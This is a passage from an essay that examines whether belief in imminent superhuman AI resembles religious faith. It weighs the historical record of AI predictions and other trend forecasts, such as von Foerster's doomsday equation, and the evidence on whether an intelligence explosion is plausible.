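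Another similarity is the belief that a power far greater than humanity will take charge of events. Horgan describes a clip in which Altman, asked about climate change, says it will not be particularly difficult to address once we have a really powerful superintelligence. Religious believers talk about God in much the same way. But a superintelligence would be a machine that needs electricity, and people could decide not to build it, whereas they could not call off the Rapture.

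The expectation most resembles a religious hope when it includes escape from death. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, an earlier attack by Horgan, cites a newspaper report that Kurzweil intends to live for hundreds of years and to resurrect the dead, including his father. But many people who expect superhuman AI don't share this hope, and their forecast doesn't depend on it. Ageing could remain very hard to cure even for a machine that outdid every living scientist.

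The last similarity is that an informed few know what is coming. Kurzweil calls people singularitarians if they understand the singularity and have thought about what it means for their own lives. Executives and investors competed for places on courses costing up to $25,000 at Singularity University, which he helped set up. They may well resemble a congregation. But in the Rapture only the faithful go to heaven, whereas hardly anyone claims that superhuman AI would save only those who expected it.

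In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and other popular writers on robotics had adopted the outlook of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers with this outlook feel trapped in a divided world and expect to pass into a new one, where they will live for ever in glorified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the division is between frail biology and machine minds, and the new body is a computer running a copy of the person.

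Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, treats superintelligence, immortality and the colonisation of space as parts of one programme in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He asks whether each is feasible and desirable, and what its promoters really want. According to Horgan, Becker shows Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calling stasis the greatest problem facing humanity, because people who stayed on Earth would have to limit their numbers and energy use. Becker also attacks longtermism, the view that the interests of the vast number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Horgan concludes that the singularity cult is a mutant form of capitalism, which would mean that its members want endless growth at least as much as they want heaven.

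Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* argues more pointedly that believers leave out how the singularity would happen. Science fiction often leaves this out too. In Vinge's novella *True Names*, the first self-aware program grows by accident out of code that a government agency left behind, and in *The Terminator* the military computer Skynet simply "got smart". Popular Science calls such an unexplained leap hand-waving, or faith, while granting that machine sentience is not impossible. This was a fair criticism of many forecasts that relied on processing power alone. It applies less to people who name a mechanism, such as AI systems taking over AI research, because others can check whether that mechanism works.

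Kurzweil rejects the comparison with religion. He says that his predictions come from data on the exponential growth of computing, and that his critics wrongly assume that progress is linear.

### Who gains from the story

People may also spread a story because they make money from it. Horgan wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his predictions or repeated them to sell books, lectures and health supplements, but his only evidence was that Kurzweil sold those things.

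James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, brought the charge against the technology industry in December 2025. He argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his observation that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. He adds that once we accept human-level AI as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built".

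The charge became topical again in September 2026, when the young researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In October the science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that interviewers had hardly asked how such people could know. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand. He sees little difference between its enthusiasts and its doomsayers, because both advertise how powerful the technology is. Ball had already claimed in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

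Employees of AI companies have reasons to exaggerate, but they also see unreleased systems and internal results, so it is not obvious that their opinions are worth less than an outsider's. Some gave up good jobs to speak, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. The expectation also did not begin with companies that had AI to sell. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls meeting believers in San Francisco, London and Oxford just over a decade ago, when AI was still largely abstract to the public. Their figurehead was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran a university institute. O'Connell did not believe them then, and thought their rationalism, taken to extremes, could amount to a kind of madness.

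The accusation of self-interest also conflicts with the accusation of faith, since a person who tells the story cynically does not believe it. Newport weighs the two in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, where he discusses a hacking test that OpenAI ran recklessly. The company may have wanted an impressive score because it was interested in a stock-market listing. But Newport thinks the people involved probably justified the risk because it served "the far grander goal of summoning a digital God".

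Part of the argument from interests would stand even if the forecast were correct. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, for the view that talk of an imminent takeover by superintelligence distracts the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that a few companies already hold. This complaint is about the story's effect on politics, and it could be entirely justified even if superhuman AI arrives in 2035. O'Sullivan's separate point about inevitability counts against anyone who calls superhuman AI certain.

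### The genetic fallacy and a better argument

Judging a claim false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene does have a ring, even though the dream was no evidence for it. Similarly, all four resemblances could hold and superhuman AI could still arrive in 2040. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is very sceptical about the long series of predicted technological dooms, but it accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and that we should evaluate it separately from the pattern.

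The comparison with religion supports a better argument, which is about how much other people's belief should count as evidence. Bayes's rule gives the answer:

odds after = odds before × P(they believe it, if it is true) / P(they believe it, if it is false)

Suppose you give superhuman AI by some date a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learn that a group of technologists expects it. If 60% of such people would expect it if it were coming and only 20% if it weren't, their expectation should triple your odds, raising your 20% to 43%. But if they long for it so much that 90% would expect it if it were coming and 80% if it weren't, your odds should be multiplied by only 1.125, raising your 20% to 22%. Horgan made the same point when he wrote that he knows smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

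This argument is sound, but it does not lower anyone's estimate below the 20% they started with. To go lower, a sceptic needs evidence against superhuman AI itself. The argument also applies only to testimony. If a believer presents a measurement or a chain of reasoning, other people can check it, and the believer's motives matter much less.

Sceptics have motives too, and they may also hold their view whatever happens. Horgan admits that ChatGPT surprised him, and says he now takes the singularity seriously because of it and because rich and powerful men believe in the singularity. Yet he stands by his 2008 verdict that the singularity is a pseudoscientific fantasy. In support, he notes that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since then, and that the mind-body problem remains unsolved. These facts about medicine and philosophy would be much the same whether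 AI systems had improved a great deal or hardly at all.

It is also hard to know which comparison to choose. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), one reader objected to classing smarter-than-human AI with the Rapture when it could as easily be classed with predictions about space travel, energy or neuroscience. People pick the class that gives the answer they already expect, a habit the reader called "reference class tennis".

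### Would they believe it whatever happened?

Defenders of the expectation often reply that it makes testable claims. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. But preachers have made testable predictions too, which weakens this reply. The followers of William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he did not, some of them decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven. A forecast differs from a faith in how its holders respond when the date passes. Someone who announces that the singularity has begun, and defines it loosely enough for this to be true, comes close to doing what those followers did.

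Many of today's believers are also frightened, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking. Coxon put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 10%, and O'Connell reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly agreed. Such estimates are common among AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

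A critic can answer that religious prophecies also contain plenty of horror, and that the tribulation comes before the kingdom. Palladium argues that millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, so a technological catastrophe that simply ends civilisation is a poor match. I find no neat answer to this in the literature, because the same writers describe both outcomes. Bostrom's followers thought that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity and that one with the right goals might do it enormous good. Fear does rule out the simple explanation that people believe in the singularity because it comforts them, but they may still enjoy the idea of living at the most important moment in history.

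The best evidence that the expectation is not a fixed faith is that believers change their dates. Ajeya Cotra decided within two months that her forecast for AI in 2026 had been too conservative. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task, without help, by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Some of the change may have been fashion, and enthusiasts would find it easy to move their dates earlier. But people who would believe the same thing whatever happened would not move their estimates by 13 years in a single year.

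### The Maes-Garreau law

One part of the religious comparison can be checked against the forecast dates. If a wish to escape death drives the forecasts, forecasters should tend to choose dates just within their own expected lifetimes.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, suspected that the expectation was a religious hope in technical form after attending the 2011 Singularity Summit. In *In the Year 9595*, published in *Scientific American*, he complained about soothsayers who predict that the biggest thing ever to happen to humanity will happen in their own lifetimes. He cited the Copernican principle, that we are not special, and said he wanted for once to hear a prophet name the year 2525 or 7510. He guessed that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence.

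The Copernican principle is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing about an event's timing. It loses force as we learn more, because someone has to be alive when any great event takes place, and those people would be wrong to rule it out just because they are not special. Shermer could also have found someone who predicted a distant date. Armstrong predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, though he writes in *AI timeline prediction data* that by 2012 he no longer stood by that prediction.

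In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about a future technology place its arrival just before the latest date at which the person making them could still be alive. He named it after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and Joel Garreau, the author of *Radical Evolution*.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the evidence for this law. Maes reportedly found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that we would copy human minds into computers. She plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case. However, Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and Maes's data no longer exist. Kelly then did a small search of his own for predictions of the singularity and found only that many people expect it within their lifetimes,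 which is a much weaker claim.

### Armstrong and Sotala's test

A proper test needs a large set of predictions that weren't chosen to make the point. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, which later became Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI*.

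Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or for some partial form of AI, he used that year without adjusting it. These choices are rough, because a survey of many researchers counts as one prediction, and "within thirty years" could mean a deadline or a range.

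In a passage headed "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. They subtracted the forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. Under the law, the differences should cluster around zero, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of it. About seven would have been that close by chance if the predicted dates had been spread evenly from forty years before each expected death to forty years after. There may therefore be a slight tendency to predict AI around the time of one's own death, but it is far weaker than the perfect match in Maes's story.

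A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* did a simpler check with the same database, assuming that everyone lives to eighty. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 put it afterwards. When the commenter counted only each person's earliest prediction, the figures were 19 and 27. Both counts are slightly biased towards predictions beyond the forecaster's lifetime, because the commenter included people of unknown age only if they would obviously be dead by their predicted date. Even so, many forecasters predicted AI for a year they did not expect to live to see.

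AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a third result, from a cleaned version of the same data. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, removed duplicates, survey summaries, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. After a few additions, the dataset had 65 predictions. If everybody expected AI on their eightieth birthday, people one year older would expect to wait one year less, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is almost zero.

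An important gap in these tests is that they only concern human-level AI, and a machine that matches people at intellectual work does not save anybody from dying. AI Impacts points out that wishful thinking should have more influence on predictions about copying minds or the singularity. The law could therefore hold for Kurzweil's circle even if it fails for the forecasts in the dataset.

### Always twenty years away

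Armstrong and Sotala found better support for a different joke about AI, that it is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. A prediction at that distance makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong until late in the forecaster's career. Experts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of their 62 predictions, and non-experts did so in 13 of 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than amateurs, and that both resembled the forecasters who had already failed.

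The comparison between experts and amateurs depended on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts. They had apparently compared predictions based on an expert's intuition with predictions based on anything else, such as models or arguments. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

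Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. The table shows his percentages beside the median dates AI Impacts found for predictions made since 2000. Researchers in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, were trying to build human-level AI directly when most of the field worked on narrower problems.

| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
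|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, though the medians for futurists and for others each come from only six predictions. The preference for dates a couple of decades away remains after the correction, because it does not depend on who counts as an expert. AI Impacts also found that people who made predictions before 2000 expected to wait about as long as those who made them later.

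### Optimists and publicity

Selection bias could explain the table without religion or fraud. People who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to spend their careers on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* therefore argues that researchers' forecasts are likely to be too early, and AGI researchers' forecasts most of all. The bias is hard to measure because AGI researchers may also know things that other people don't. AI Impacts treats the gaps between the groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on the bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else.

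Early dates also get more publicity. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and those who expect it later probably won't, so someone collecting predictions will find only the early ones. Similarly, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, the original dataset counted this as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. These problems affect surveys less, because researchers ask everyone the same question, and surveys tend to give later dates than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts puts the difference at less than a decade.

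Corrections of this size matter a lot to a forecast of human-level AI by 2033, but less to the claim that it will come within the lifetime of a child born this year.

The people who made all these predictions relied on intuition or compared computers with brains, then waited decades to learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala stressed that experts judge well when they get quick feedback and badly when they get none. Forecasters who predict next year's time horizons now get feedback within months, as Cotra did. But Armstrong and Sotala also said that people predict progress fairly well when it takes only work and money, and hardly at all when it needs a new idea. Extending METR's trend to superhuman AI assumes that the remaining progress needs only work and money, and no forecaster has yet had feedback on that assumption.

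## How have dated predictions and confident denials turned out?

Many older forecasts of human-level AI have now reached their deadlines, and people can also check several confident statements about what machines would not do. The fair way to grade both is to compare what the person said would happen, and by when, with what did happen. A common measure for forecasts given as probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who is certain and wrong scores 1, the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

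### Machines that were due by now

Markoff (2016) recalled in *When Is the Singularity?* that The New York Times had reported in 1958 on a US Navy plan to build a "thinking machine" from the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks. The machine was to take about a year to build and cost about $100,000. A few years later John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told his Pentagon funders that a machine with human-level intelligence was a decade away.

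Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The best-known prediction of this kind appeared in 1970, when Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the reporter had misquoted him. His record hardly depends on that quotation, because he had written in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

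| Who and when | What they predicted | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1958 | A thinking machine | About 1959 | Wrong |
| McCarthy, early 1960s | Human-level AI | Early 1970s | Wrong |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI substantially solved | 1990s | Wrong |
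| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | Average human intelligence | 1978 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power for a humanlike mind at $10 million | 2010 | Right about the computing power |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |

I. J. Good scores better than Simon because he expressed some doubt. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, Good's Brier score is 0.36, only a little worse than a coin toss. Simon, who expressed no doubt, scores 1.

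Hans Moravec's hardware forecast is the most instructive about method, because it held up, yet anyone who had used it to date human-level AI would have been badly wrong. In *Mind Children* he estimated that a humanlike mind needed ten trillion operations a second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would provide them before 2010. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine of roughly that speed out of 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million, but nobody had developed a humanlike mind to run on it. Moravec may have set the requirement too low, and he later raised it tenfold, but computers soon passed the higher figure as well.

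Missed deadlines are a good reason to distrust the next date based on intuition, but they are weak evidence that the event will never happen. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1990, after people had mocked the missed deadline for two decades, Ray Kurzweil correctly predicted that it would happen by 2000.

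### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for people to grade them as a group. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has separate chapters on life in 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By his own count, 86% were entirely or essentially correct.

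Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the database of AI predictions, asked volunteers to mark the same chapter. They judged it right about as often as wrong. He repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and more than half of the verdicts were plainly "false".

Kurzweil and the volunteers differ partly because of how the predictions are worded. Many say that people will commonly use some device, and a generous marker can give credit if the device merely exists. But some predictions failed on any reading. Most people did not write by dictating to a computer in 2009, and paper books had not become rare by 2019.

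Getting half of his ten-year predictions right is respectable, as Armstrong thought. But Kurzweil's predictions did much worse at twenty years, and his date for human-level AI was thirty years away when he published it. His record therefore gives some reason to take him seriously about the direction of technology, but little reason to rely on his dates of 2029 and 2045.

### The year the population was due to become infinite

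Predictions that extend a measured trend can fail, as intuition can, even though anyone can check the data behind them. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams took a law of acceleration he had drawn from the doubling of coal output and extended it to human thought. Fisher and Severini recount that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot did the same for the world's population, with far better data. Their article in *Science* had the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of the population from the time of Christ onwards and fitted a formula to them:

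N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and *N* goes to infinity. The exact day was von Foerster's birthday, chosen as a joke, but the year came from the data, give or take five and a half years.

The formula also had a theory behind it. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people who can communicate will cooperate, and that a larger population will find better ways to feed and protect itself. The percentage growth rate should then rise as the population grows, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant and each doubling takes equally long. In their formula, the population doubles roughly whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. Counting from 1960, the first doubling takes 33 years, the second 17 and the third 8, so infinitely many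 fit in before the end of 2026. Solomonoff's argument about computers that keep halving the time to their next doubling has the same mathematical form.

The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%. Its creators calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Given this record, they thought they could predict it to within about ten years.

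The table compares the formula with what happened. The actual populations come from FRED's *Population, Total for World* for 1975, Population Matters' *World population* for 2000, and *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024) for 2020. The growth rates in the formula column are 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
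|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

In 1975 the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. By 2000 the formula's prediction was 12% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

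The growth rate had peaked long before that, in 1963, at just over 2% a year (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). The process it described therefore broke down three years after the formula was published. The total still stayed close to the curve for another thirty years, because the formula required only one doubling in that time, which a population growing at ordinary rates could manage. After that, the formula required rates that no human population has ever had.

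Demographers objected from the beginning, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* recounts. One objection was that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby, so the formula had to fail at some point. But the formula's doubling time didn't fall below nine months until 2025, so this was no reason to expect it to fail in 2000. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that events would discredit this prediction faster than any before it. The prediction did fail, but later than he expected, which is fairly common with confident denials.

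Von Foerster's prediction failed because people began to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall argues that von Foerster's mathematics was valid but that he mistook a temporary demographic change for a timeless law. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the data and reached a compatible result. He found that a curve of this type fit well, but only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, the population followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the single formula covering two thousand years combined two different processes and could not have been used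 to predict the third that followed.

Enthusiasts can also defend a failing curve by adjusting it. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still maintained that no significant deviation from von Foerster's formula was clearly observable, but it used a version with a later doomsday, around 2040, and a larger constant. That version gives 8 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion, while the original gives almost 11 billion. Yakovenko now predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but at the recent growth of 70 million people a year, it will pass that figure well before then.

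Von Foerster's defenders think it is unfair to treat his article as a forecast. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that he expected some social or biological control to stop the growth. The article does call for such a control, and its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before. But the article was at least partly serious, since it also concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

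Alexander's *1960* (2019) connects this failure to AI. More people had meant more inventions, which had allowed more people to live. This loop broke when inventions no longer led to more people. Alexander suggests that AI could restore it, because companies could turn money into researchers without waiting for anyone to grow up. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion therefore needs evidence beyond a well-fitting curve that every link in the new loop will hold.

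### What the sceptics said

People often credit the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, as they do Minsky, with a stronger statement than he made. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) he mocked Simon and Newell's chess prediction by pointing out that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had only described the programs of the day, and he was right about the date, since the prediction he mocked did fail. But he also thought that strong players see what matters in a position in a way that programs could not match by searching through moves. This turned out to be wrong, since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching through moves.

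That same year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at the board game Go. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The victory led some people in Silicon Valley to announce that genuine thinking machines were close.

Markoff wrote his article as a reply to them, and The New York Times published it that April under the headline "When Is the Singularity? Probably Not in Your Lifetime". Nobody can judge the headline yet, because a reader who was thirty in 2016 may live until the late 2060s. His reasons are easier to check. He said that Moore's law was about to stall, and called this further evidence that there would be no quick path to thinking machines. Transistors did become harder to shrink, but AI companies bought far more chips and used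 designs better suited to neural networks, so their models kept improving. He also said that most researchers expected people not to be obsolete for a long time, if ever. In a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a month or two later, 352 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. That would be by 2061, when the thirty-year-old reader would be 75.

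Most sceptics, like most enthusiasts, have avoided giving numbers. The best exception is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. The organisers paid them to be accurate and to persuade one another.

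One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this result and to the scores language models reached on three other tests, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

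| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on 57 academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. Even a careful forecaster will see a 2.3% event happen about once in 43 attempts, so a single bad score could be bad luck. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. The experts were also too pessimistic, but multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that they gave the actual results about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This exaggerates their advantage, because a better language model tends to improve all four results at once.

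The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 32 times the actual amount. Across the 38 questions that organisers could settle by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

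That result is consistent with the failure of von Foerster's curve. The tournament's questions covered the next three years, and many concerned things that change slowly. Von Foerster's curve was also accurate for a while, and failed once it required several doublings in a range that nobody had ever observed.

### Two scenarios that people can grade

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in some detail. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, contrasts it with the superforecasters' 2.3% and says it has held up surprisingly well. Williams is himself sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, so he had no reason to exaggerate the forecast's accuracy.

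Kokotajlo correctly predicted a boom in chatbots, training runs costing $100 million, American restrictions on AI chip exports, and models that do better by writing out their reasoning before they answer. He underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He thought AI would learn to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He expected governments and companies to use AI for propaganda and censorship so heavily that the internet would split into ideological territories, which has not happened on anything like that scale.

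*AI 2027*, which he and his co-authors published in April 2025, makes more numerical predictions. For example, it forecast that by the middle of that year AI agents would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best published score was about 75% in August and 81% at the end of the year. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they concluded that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but that most of the events they described were on schedule.

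A lag of this size would delay the scenario's date for AI doing all of a company's programming by only a year. The scenario puts this in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace it would take 35 months, until March 2028. This assumes that benchmarks measure the right thing, which Naam's figures on real work give good reason to doubt. The authors graded their own predictions honestly, but their grades are based mostly on the kind of tests on which AI does best.

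### How much a correct forecast is worth

Kokotajlo's record also benefits from a selection effect, because many people write scenarios and readers later remember the ones that came true. If fifty people had each had a 5% chance of doing as well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been 92%. His scenario contains many specific claims, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but its accuracy is less impressive than if he had been the only person to try.

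The larger difficulty is that people with very different views of superhuman AI could have predicted the same milestones. Suppose Anna thinks AI will improve at everything until it surpasses us in the 2030s. Ben thinks it will master tasks whose answers a computer can check, but lag in judgement for decades. Carl thinks language models are about to stop improving. In 2022, Anna and Ben might both have given AI a 50% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Carl might have given it 2%. The medal multiplies the odds of Anna's view against Carl's by 25, but doesn't change the odds of Anna's view against Ben's.

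This is roughly the position in 2026. Anyone who shared Carl's view should have lost most of their confidence in it, and should listen more to the people who predicted the medal. To choose between Anna and Ben, we need evidence on questions where they disagree, such as whether AI gets better at choosing research directions or at long tasks that nobody checks.

People easily confuse a milestone with the abilities they expect to come with it, as they did with chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it also had general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. Today's language models are far more general, since the same model can prove theorems and write software. An Olympiad medal is therefore better evidence of general ability than the chess title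 was, though nobody has a reliable way to say how much better.

The tournament's organisers compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with that person's estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI, and the correlations were all close to zero. So the people who were best at three-year questions had no common view about what would happen by 2100. This may change as more questions reach their deadlines. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AI with general human-level ability exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

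## Would human-level AI lead quickly to something far beyond it?

I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion unquestionable. The main theoretical objection is that improvements may become harder to find as AI gets better. If the difficulty rises faster than AI's ability to overcome it, each step beyond the human level will take longer than the last.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case for scepticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave them several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doesn't call this physically impossible, but he thinks the people who predict it need strong evidence and haven't supplied it.

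### Thorstad's five arguments

In a model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad's first objection is that such growth is too unusual for a few suggestive considerations to make it credible. This is a fair response to Bostrom's curve, which has the same shape as von Foerster's doomsday equation, but it is weaker against milder forecasts. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He treats this as too slow for the usual idea of an explosion, though most people now alive would still live to see it.

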